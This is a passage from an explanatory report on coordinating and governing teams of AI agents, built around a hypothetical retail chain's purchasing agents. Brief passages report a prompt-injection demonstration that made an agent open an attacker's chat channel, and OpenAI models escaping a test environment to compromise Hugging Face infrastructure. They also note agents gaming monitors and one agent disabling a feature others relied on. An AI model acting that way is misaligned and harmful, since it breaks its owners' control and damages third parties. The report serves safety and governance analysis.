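Central coordination did the most harm in a Minecraft planning task, where success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with a centralised team. Independent teams did even worse, at 17.0%. To make a stone wall, a single agent could look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. The lead agent instead assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget. Central coordination also reduced success on command-line tasks, from 34.4% to 27.8%,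 but made little difference to web research, office tasks and software repairs.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in one check, but the corresponding term in their statistical model was no longer significant in a stricter test. If the pattern is real, teams built on the stronger models of late 2026 have less room to improve on a single agent on these benchmarks.

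The fixed budget also puts large teams at a disadvantage. The number of turns roughly tripled when a team grew from four agents to eight, leaving less of the budget for each agent's own work. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents, and other studies have also found limits at about this size. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried teams of up to seven and got the best performance at an intermediate level of complexity. Even then, fewer than half of the solved tasks gave the same result from run to run. In application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

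A different design can raise these limits. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), researchers at Meta had agents coordinate through a shared medium, with no lead agent and no direct messages. The paper reports gains on every benchmark as the number of agents grew to eight, and further scaling up to 128. The system also kept working when some agents dropped out midway.

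### Habits that appear only in a group

Suppose regional agents share lorries in pairs, with a new partner each week, and each pair must agree on a delivery day. Tuesday and Thursday suit them equally well. Head office tests each agent alone and finds that it picks each day half the time. The fleet may still be more likely to settle on one day than the other.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied an abstract version of this problem. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies of one model, and each agent named a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five meetings, but its prompt did not mention a wider population. They tested four models, and with each one the whole population came to agree on a single letter,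 within 15 rounds for three of the models. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

Groups often favoured one letter even when individual agents had no initial preference. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M with no history, they chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By their third meeting, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and this lead grew as they met others who already favoured M.

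The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had tried M and then Q, failing to match both times, returned to M in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. Testing an agent with no history cannot reveal this difference.

Head office could test one agent with many invented histories. With two letters and five remembered meetings, there are only 1,024 possible histories, but with ten letters there are 10 billion. Running several trial fleets would be easier. If six fleets all settled on the same day, there would be only about a 3% chance of that happening without a bias. Head office could then assign some regions to the other day so that the lorries don't all arrive at the warehouse on a Tuesday.

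Once a population had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other one. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% (16 of 24 Llama 2 agents), depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

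One faulty or hijacked agent could therefore change the habits of some fleets, while others would resist a large minority. These models are old and the letters had no consequences, so the percentages don't apply to current purchasing agents. Head office would have to measure the threshold in its own fleet for each convention that matters.

### What happens when all the agents are copies?

A fleet whose agents share a model or design is a monoculture. Suppose 100 purchasing agents each have a 1% chance of failing in any week. If their failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per week. The probability that ten or more fail in the same week is about 1 in 13 million, and the probability that all 100 do is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

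Now suppose the agents are copies with one shared flaw, and in 1% of weeks something triggers it, such as a supplier changing its invoice format. Each agent still fails in 1% of weeks, and the average is still one failure a week. But now the whole fleet stops buying at once, about every two years. Head office can't tell the two fleets apart by examining one agent's record, however long it is.

Most fleets will fall between these extremes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of N agents is as reliable as averaging those of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are as reliable as about nine independent ones, and no fleet can match more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence.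 One of the method's two parameters, β, is near zero if the team has reached a hard limit and positive if more agents would still help.

Shared faults are a practical problem in large teams of coding agents. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has run thousands of agents on one project. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a major problem tended to recur across many agents. At one point, so many ran the same command to restore old files that they got in each other's way. But when agents are identical, one correction to their shared prompt can fix all of them.

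Using different models is most valuable for checking. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three, but if the reviewers are identical, all three miss the same 10%. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor varied the reviewers' models and what they could see. Some saw a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the code. No reviewer caught everything, but together they caught more than any one of them did.

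Mixing models throughout a team can make it perform worse. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model, but decentralised teams gained 2 points from mixing. Different models may also make the same errors, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

### Which rules did developers of large teams keep?

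Cursor's first system gave all agents equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and that 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin's team then tried several other arrangements while building a web browser.

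| Rule or structure | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A judge decides when the work is finished | Agents followed instructions well enough without it | Dropped |
| One integrator checks and merges all work | Hundreds of workers queued for it | Dropped |
| Every change must be free of errors | Work stopped while many agents tried to fix the same small fault | Dropped |
| Planners divide the project and create sub-planners | Every part of the project had an owner | Kept |
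| Each worker has its own copy of the code and reports only to its planner | Workers could concentrate on one task | Kept |

The rule against errors caused trouble because many agents tried to fix the same error at once, just as the purchasing agents all reorder the same missing crates. After Lin's team relaxed the rule, small errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate. The relaxed rule worked for the browser, although Lin adds that a final repair pass is needed before release.

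Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). After about a week, the browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, though rather slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because an agent had switched that feature off while others were still working on it.

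Lin's team added more central rules to its next system. Planners had to record design decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to refer to it. A neutral agent resolved conflicts between changes. When a worker reported that a file had grown too large, the system blocked further changes to it until another agent had split it up. Agents had been too reluctant to touch core code, so the team let them break it on purpose if they left an explanation.

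To compare the two systems, Lin's team had each one rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced 68,000 changes in two hours and more than 70,000 conflicts, and Lin's team paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a hidden test suite. Across four combinations of models, the new system scored between 73% and 85% after four hours, and the old one scored between 11% and 77%. Lin's team changed many rules at once, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

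*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, succeeded with a design much closer to the one Cursor had abandoned. It ran up to 1,024 agents with identical instructions and no leader. Each agent reads what others have done, announces a task, does it in a private copy of the code, checks the result and merges it. If two agents announce overlapping tasks, they message each other to resolve the conflict.

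On five very hard programming tasks with a six-hour limit, one agent passed an average of 19.3% of the tests, 8 agents passed 20.7% and 128 passed 28.8%. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128. Increasing the number of agents eightfold to 1,024 raised it by another 4.2 percentage points, to 55.1%.

These gains don't contradict the limits Kim and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues split a fixed budget among the agents in a team, whereas Zhan and colleagues gave each agent its own budget, so a team of 128 had 768 agent-hours and a single agent had six. Adding agents this way makes sense when time is short and computing power is plentiful.

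The larger groups also developed their own division of labour. With 128 agents, workers began to choose reviewers by experience, and two of them devised a merging procedure that others adopted. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would have to design such organisations, but now concludes that AI can learn to organise work. However, the Microsoft agents organised their work within a framework that people had built. Its shared workspace, record of claims and five-step routine are central rules, even though no central agent assigns the work.

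A rule that suits one model may fail with another. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite test, but it fell into runaway spirals, apparently because it took emphatic wording in the prompts too literally. Zhan and colleagues ran more than a thousand agents on the same model. Head office should retest its rules whenever it changes the model.

Other developers have run large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. In a commercial software project, 64 copies of an early Claude Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Ordinary use was far more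 cautious. In late 2025, a study cited by The Decoder found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Mistakes in software and formal proofs are also unusually easy to find and undo. Reid and colleagues note that programs can check an agent's code and that errors show up quickly. A coding team can tolerate a steady rate of small errors because it can undo a bad change minutes later. A purchasing agent's mistaken order for 4,000 crates can be harder to undo, because the supplier may already have loaded the lorry.

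## Who enforces the rules when agents belong to different organisations?

The retail chain can change the rules for its own purchasing agents, but it can't inspect, instruct or stop an agent that belongs to another company. Once a supplier has loaded the lorry, for example, the chain needs the supplier's consent to cancel an order. Rules for both sides have to come from an agreement between the companies, from the systems their agents share, or from the law. Companies can already write such agreements, but much of the shared technology is still missing, and lawyers have yet to work out how many existing laws apply to agents.

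### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that may interact. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as the chain does with its 20 purchasing agents. That organisation can set each agent's permissions, read every log and shut down all the agents.

Under federated governance, the organisations may write the common rules together, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them for everyone who joins. Sometimes the participants share a goal, as in a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, where 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Other participants, such as buyers and sellers, have conflicting interests. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though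 people still negotiate for the suppliers.

In an open environment, agents can't count on any common rules. A purchasing agent that finds an unknown seller on the web may not know who owns it, or even whether it is an agent. Reid and colleagues explain that the purchasing agent's owner can restrict it to a few safe actions, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option is a form of polycentric governance, which means governance by several partly independent centres.

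The tier depends on where an organisation deploys an agent, so one agent can work in all three. If the northern purchasing agent asks the southern one for spare crates, head office can correct a misunderstanding by changing both agents. If the northern agent buys through a marketplace, head office can change only its own side and has to persuade the supplier or the marketplace to change the rest. If the seller is unknown, head office can only restrict its own agent or refuse to deal.

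### One order, two deadlines

Suppose the northern agent orders 600 crates from Alder, one of the chain's suppliers. Both companies' software has a "deadline" field, and both agents enter Friday. The chain means the day the crates must reach its warehouse, while Alder means the day they must leave its depot. The drive takes two days, so the crates arrive on Sunday and miss a Saturday promotion.

Reid and colleagues give "deadline" as an example of a word that two agents from different organisations can interpret differently. Neither agent reports an error, because each acts correctly on its own reading.

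Head office might notice the problem on Wednesday, but by then Alder has set the crates aside and hired a lorry, so the chain cannot cancel the order on its own. The companies may also struggle to work out what went wrong, because neither can read the other's log. The chain's log records what its agent asked for, and Alder's records how the order moved through the depot.

| Problem | What one company can do | What the agreement can do | What shared infrastructure can do |
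|---|---|---|---|
| Two meanings of "deadline" | Test its agent against simulated suppliers | Define the terms and require joint tests | Enforce a message format and host the tests |
| No way to cancel alone | Require human approval for large orders | Set a cancellation period and name an arbitrator | Hold each order until the period ends |
| Split logs | Keep full records of its own agent | Require companies to share evidence and report incidents | Link records to verified owners and make tampering visible |

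A company that tests alone has to guess how other companies' agents behave. Reid and colleagues suggest that it could use copies of its own agent as stand-ins. That would miss the error here, because both copies would interpret "deadline" as the chain does. A joint test with Alder's real agent would find it, if someone checked when the simulated crates arrived.

The shared messaging system can reject orders that don't follow a common format, or schema. But if the schema requires only that "deadline" contain a date, an order with a Friday deadline is accepted even if one agent takes Friday to mean departure from the depot and another takes it to mean arrival at the warehouse. The agreement should replace the field with separate ones for departure and arrival.

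Both agents can also confirm the terms before an order becomes binding. Each should state the result it expects, such as 600 crates at the northern warehouse by 18:00 on Friday, so that a program or a person can spot any difference between the two statements. Repeating "deadline: Friday" would not show whether the agents interpret it the same way.

### Cancelling an order and settling a dispute

An agent can also commit its owner to a deal that the owner no longer allows. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again just before committing. Now the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

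A cancellation period gives people time to catch such mistakes. If Alder's lorry leaves four hours after an order, a two-hour period would cause little delay, but a two-day period would rule out urgent orders. Agents could also abuse free cancellation. An agent that needs 600 crates could order 600 from each of three suppliers and cancel two of the orders later, tying up 1,800 crates in the meantime. A cancellation fee would discourage this.

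A cancellation period can't bring back confidential data, because the chain can't be sure that the recipient has deleted every copy. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents use placeholders instead. The northern agent would write a marker where a customer's address belongs, and a separate program would fill in the address only if the recipient is allowed to have it.

To help settle disputes, companies can cryptographically sign their records and combine them in a shared log. Alder's signature shows that Alder endorsed a record, but not that the record is true. Even a complete and accurate log might not settle the argument about the crates, because both companies' records contain "deadline: Friday". The companies need to agree, preferably before the first order, whose definition applies and who arbitrates.

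All these controls depend on the agents staying in the shared environment. If Alder's agent sends a link and proposes to continue on another chat service, the common log and the cancellation period may no longer apply. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that a planted instruction could make an agent open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker. Head office can guard against this on its own by letting its agents use only approved channels.

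### Proving whom an agent represents

A shared log is of little use if nobody knows who owns the agents in it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents could prove facts such as ownership with verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements. A marketplace might sign a statement that an agent belongs to Alder and has completed 500 sales. Alder's agent keeps the statement and shows it to the northern agent, which checks the signature. The northern agent should accept the statement only if it trusts the marketplace.

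Each agent would also have a lasting identifier linked to its cryptographic keys, so that others can check which messages it signed. Agents could use zero-knowledge proofs to keep some information private. For example, the northern agent could show that it has the 6,720 to pay for the crates without disclosing the chain's weekly budget of 100,000. Alder might raise the price if it knew the budget.

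Alder also needs to know what the northern agent may do on the chain's behalf. Many websites already use the standards OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act on someone's account with limited permissions, and OpenID Connect, which confirms who the person is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by South and colleagues to add credentials for agents to both standards, and to turn permissions written in ordinary language into settings that an auditor can check. The paper's own scheme would also give each agent a legal registration, tied to a person or company by signed documents. If a credential allowed an agent to spend 10,000, the documents would show that its owner had legally granted that authority.

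It is less clear what should count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* notes that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single agent is often several instances running on different models. If Alder runs 40 copies under one key, the chain knows which company to hold responsible for the late crates, but Alder may not know which copy made the mistake. Giving each copy its own identifier would help Alder trace the fault.

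However, separate identifiers make it easier for one owner to pose as many. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If those people owned all the agents, a reputation system that counted each agent's praise separately would give each owner about 88 votes on average, while a system that had ownership records could count each owner once.

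Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for identifiers and credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues either to agents. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free security certificates automatically. A commercial platform has little reason to do the same for agents it doesn't control.

Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because without a central provider no one can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If credentials last a day, an agent that loses its authority an hour after renewal can still present a valid one for another 23 hours. Shorter periods reduce this risk but work poorly for long-running agents.

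Agents are easier to identify inside an established network. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase.

### Governed markets for agents

Identifying agents makes it possible to set conditions for trading. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market built around such conditions. The researchers worry that many specialised agents could together become as capable as a general intelligence without anyone noticing, but most of their proposals would also suit ordinary purchasing agents.

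To enter this market, Alder would register its agent's key and prove its own legal identity. The agent would get only the tools and data it needs for its role. Before a high-stakes task, it would place a deposit in escrow, and an injured party could receive the deposit if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Payment could depend on a program that checks whether the seller has met the contract's terms. The program might need only a warehouse scan to confirm a delivery of crates, but it would need an AI judge to assess a market report, and the seller might be able to manipulate that judge.

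The market would also have circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity becomes dangerous. Suppose Alder cuts its price slightly and 500 buying agents switch to it at once. Alder then raises its price, the agents all move to its rival Birch, and Birch raises its price too. The market could first limit how often agents may switch, although even this would delay some honest orders. It would pause all non-essential trading only if the limit failed.

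Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of monitoring from the agents so that they can't game it. An operator can do this and still publish the penalties, as in the Cournot experiment. But a supplier that loses access because it crossed a secret threshold would struggle to contest the decision.

Careful agents may also lose business to careless ones. Suppose an agent with thorough safety checks costs 1.00 per order and one without them costs 0.90. The careless agent causes a loss of 50 to someone else once in 100 orders, and the careful one does so once in 500. Buyers who compare only prices choose the careless agent. If each agent had to pay for the losses it caused, the careless one would cost 1.40 per order and the careful one 1.10. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for the harm they cause to others, and certifying safe agents so that they can charge more. They concede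 that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

### How separate should an agent market be?

*Virtual Agent Economies* considers how far trouble in such a market could spread to the rest of the economy. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could contain a crash. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, because nobody could use it to buy real crates.

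No single company can decide how separate the agent economy should be from the human economy. If one company's agents trade only in an insulated market while its competitors' agents trade freely on the web, a crash can still reach that company through its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without coordination, a large agent economy will emerge without anyone designing it, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

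They also propose three levels of oversight, since people can't review every trade. Programs would flag suspicious activity, a second automated system would place temporary holds and gather evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases. If the programs flagged 1% of a market's 10,000 daily orders and the second system passed on 5% of those, people would review five cases a day. But no person would see a fraud that the programs had missed.

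Companies and people with better agents may get better deals. To offset this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user an equal budget of virtual currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, nobody would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. A more capable agent could still bid more skilfully with the same budget, so equal budgets would reduce the advantage without removing it.

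Neither paper tests these designs. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised trials on limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

### The case for shared infrastructure, and its costs

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept that developers should train agents to behave well, but argue that agents also need shared systems outside the agents themselves. These would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

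Hyland-Wood and colleagues offer some support for this view. They distinguish between controls inside the model, controls around one agent, and controls where agents interact. In their simulated town, a control around one agent did not give enough protection. They also cite a stronger result for such controls, in which rechecking suspicious actions and passing critical ones to a trusted model raised safety from 50% to 96%. The two findings are compatible because an owner can do a lot to restrain its own agent, but others benefit only if the owner installs the control and keeps it running.

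Shared infrastructure can also concentrate power. If Alder needs a credential from the only trusted registry, whoever runs that registry can put Alder out of business. *Virtual Agent Economies* says lawmakers might ban transactions with unregistered agents, which would make the registry even more powerful. *Distributional AGI Safety* lists capture of the infrastructure among the problems regulators must deal with and recommends a balance between central and decentralised oversight. Identifiers that don't depend on a central registry reduce the danger, but then nobody can make agents use them.

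People may also lose track of what the infrastructure contains. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on tools that agents can find and use through a common protocol. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A faulty tool listed in a shared registry can affect agents at companies that have no dealings with each other.

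Voluntary standards may fail to spread because an identity system is of little use until others join. If 10% of agents use compatible credentials and agents meet at random, the two agents can verify each other in only 1% of meetings. If 50% use them, that rises to 25%. Reid and colleagues also warn that Microsoft, Amazon and Google may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently. A large marketplace could solve the problem by requiring credentials from everyone who wants to trade, but that would give the marketplace the power that critics fear.

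### What is binding in late 2026

For now, a contract is the most direct way for the chain and Alder to set rules for both agents. It can't bind an unknown seller that never signed it. The identity standards are voluntary unless a contract, a marketplace or a law requires them.

Governments have mostly issued guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance and draw on it for two measures: tagging data with its origin, so investigators can trace an attack from agent to agent, and mapping which data crosses between organisations. Australia's cybersecurity agency and its Five Eyes partners have also published advice on adopting agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent standards in early 2026, but its standards are voluntary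 unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

The EU AI Act is binding law that puts duties on the companies that provide or use AI systems, but it has no separate rules for agents that deal with each other. It requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but this duty doesn't cover dealings between agents. Buying crates is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the Act's stricter duties would not normally apply to the chain's order. Nothing in the Act requires the chain and Alder to define "deadline" in the same way, join their logs or test their agents together.

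The Act does require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. This shows that a company can use the reporting channel, but not that every company would, or that the Act would cover a less dramatic failure between two purchasing agents. According to the same article, recent assessments suggest US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

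Liability is also unsettled when several agents contribute to a loss. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much like a corporation. That might help if Alder's agents and those of a haulier and a warehouse together delayed the crates, but lawmakers would still have to decide which of the three companies pays.

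## What if the centre itself errs or abuses its authority?

A bad rule from head office can affect every region at once, whereas a bad order from one purchasing agent affects one delivery. Central errors are well documented because large internet companies publish detailed accounts of their outages. Most of these accounts concern conventional automation rather than AI agents, but the systems are similarly arranged, with a centre issuing rules that many local programs apply. There is much less evidence about AI centres that abuse their authority. The most direct test so far is a mathematical model and a set of simulations from October 2026.

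### A blank field at Google Cloud

Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Every region runs its own copy and reads policies from its own database, but Google sends policy changes to all the databases within seconds. In June 2025 one such change crashed Service Control around the world. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

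The fault dated from 29 May, when Google added a new kind of quota check. Engineers released the code region by region, but it would run only when a policy required it, and none did yet. The staged release therefore never tested the broken code, which could not handle a policy with blank fields. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. It reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash and restart repeatedly.

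Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new check and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. The smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. In a preliminary notice, Google Workspace (2025) put the whole incident at three hours.

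The outage also disabled Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice. Some also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to send out policy data in stages, even where every region needs the same data, and to keep new features off by default. It also promised that programs would wait random periods before retrying and that Service Control would let requests through if one of its checks failed.

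### Old and new plans at Amazon

On the night of 19 October 2025, other programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in northern Virginia. DNS, the internet's address system, had lost every address for DynamoDB's main entry point there. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a central planner and three workers. The planner regularly writes a new plan assigning DynamoDB's traffic to machines. The workers, each in a separate location, apply these plans independently so the service can survive the loss of any one of them. Before it starts, a worker checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

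Plan numbers, which are invented here, make the sequence easier to follow:

1. Worker A takes plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and is then held up by unusual delays.
2. The planner keeps writing plans. Worker B takes plan 140 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. Worker A, still relying on its old check, replaces plan 140 with plan 100 at DynamoDB's main address.
4. Worker B's clean-up deletes plans that are much older than 140. Plan 100 is among them, and deleting it removes all the addresses in use.

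The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so none of the workers could apply a newer plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began.

Other services took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to restore so many leases at once that its attempts timed out and went back in the queue.

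Such a queue can become permanent. Suppose a manager handles 100 requests a minute, receives 1,000 at once, and each request expires after five minutes. The manager completes 500 in time. It then spends five minutes on the 500 that have expired, while the requests replacing them wait and expire in turn. EC2's engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited new work and restarted some of the managing machines, which cleared the queues.

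Automatic health checks then removed working equipment from service because network settings had not yet reached some new machines. Engineers turned off the automatic removal until EC2 had recovered. The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., after about 14 and a half hours.

AWS disabled the planner and its workers worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. A fleet monitor could have a limit like the one on health checks. For example, if head office's monitor can halt at most three of the 20 purchasing agents without a person's approval, a faulty alarm cannot stop the whole chain.

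### Central errors that reached AI agents

On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that certain requests then disrupted the filter and reduced its capacity. Customers in the United States and on the global service received more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The disruption affected every Gemini model on the platform, as well as customer-service products and Google's own support agent, which depend on them. Engineers restored the old configuration and added capacity.

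A less obvious failure affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three central changes that made the agent worse. One reduced the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive.

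The third was a central instruction that, from 16 April, limited Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Users had begun to complain in early March, but each change affected different users at different times, and the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. Anthropic now plans to test every such instruction more broadly, on each model separately, and to release changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable.

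With gradual release, head office can detect a crash quickly, but a small decline takes much longer to detect. Suppose a new rule lowers the share of successful purchases from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test, head office needs about 2,900 purchases under each rule. At 30 purchases a day in each region, comparing one region under the new rule with one under the old rule would take 98 days. Splitting the 20 regions into two groups of ten would cut this to ten days, but half the chain would have the worse rule during the trial.

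### Releasing and reversing a rule

Two outages at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also began with central changes. According to InfoQ (2026), near-instant changes to its worldwide configuration disrupted traffic for more than two hours on 18 November 2025. Another such change, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes.

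Cloudflare then built a tool, Snapstone, that releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. For one of its systems, changes go to free customers first and the most critical customers last. That system's release process ran more than 50 times in one week in 2026, so staged releases don't have to be rare or slow.

Head office could try a new purchasing rule in one region for a day, then in five, then in all 20. If the rule mistakenly blocks every order, it blocks 30 orders in the first stage instead of 600. But the trial must actually use the rule, which Google's staged release did not do. A new rule about emergency orders may look harmless for weeks if nobody in the trial region has an emergency, so head office should also submit a test emergency order.

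Some faults appear only when every agent has the rule. For example, the 15% ordering limit from the stock model would pass a trial in five regions. Head office would need to simulate the full fleet first and keep watching after the last stage.

The order of release can matter too. Suppose head office moves 3,000 of the weekly budget from the southern region to the northern one. If the north's quota rises on Monday and the south's falls on Wednesday, the regions may together spend 103,000 in between. Lowering the southern quota first keeps the total within 100,000.

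Delay is harmful when a rule closes a security hole. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported in November that companies were rushing to fix flaws found by AI, and that some of the fixes had caused outages. Head office can shorten the stages for an urgent rule without skipping them. Google's policy crashed Service Control almost immediately, so running it in one region for even a few minutes would have exposed the fault.

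Amazon's failure calls for a different safeguard. Worker A checked its plan's version but applied the plan much later, like purchasing agents that read a shared budget counter before ordering. The system should check the version in the same step as it makes the change. Each address would store its current plan's number and accept only a higher one, so an address with plan 140 would reject plan 100. The clean-up should also skip any plan that is still in use.

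Agents should also restart at random times. Suppose 6,000 agents lose contact with a rule service that can answer 100 requests a second. If they all reconnect at once, most requests fail, and agents that retry after the same fixed delay collide again. If each agent picks a random moment in the next two minutes, the service receives about 50 requests a second. Service Control lacked a related method, randomised exponential backoff, in which an agent picks each retry time at random from a period that grows after every failure. This reduces the load even if the service can handle fewer requests than expected.

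Engineers also need a way to reach the system when its usual controls are down. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage of its network could lock out the people trying to repair it. It created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. The equivalent for head office would be a way to withdraw a rule without relying on the rule service.

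### Should agents continue when the rule service is down?

Google wants Service Control to *fail open*, letting requests through when a check fails, rather than *fail closed* and block them. Cloudflare's systems first try the last configuration that worked. If there is none, each system fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service.

For a single rule, whether agents should continue or wait depends on the likely harm from each choice. Let v be the share of actions that would break the rule, h the harm from each violation and c the harm from delaying one action. Allowing actions does less harm if vh is less than c. Suppose 1% of orders would break a rule and delaying an order does 5 units of harm. If each violation does 200 units, allowing an order does 2 on average, so it makes sense to continue. If each violation does 2,000, the average rises to 20,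 and the agents should wait.

This calculation fails if someone can exploit the outage. An attacker who knows that the check fails open has a reason to crash it first, and v may then be close to 100%. For the retail chain, the choices might be these:

| Rule | When the rule service is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly budget | Spend only from a reserve set aside earlier | The cap holds without the shared counter |
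| Approved suppliers | Use the last valid list | The list changes slowly |
| Sealed quotes | Block emails to suppliers | Nobody can take back a leaked price |
| Standard order format | Allow the order | Staff can correct the format later |

Each of the 20 regional agents could have a reserve of 500. Head office would keep this 10,000 out of the shared budget, so total spending would stay within 100,000 even if every agent spent its reserve during the same outage.

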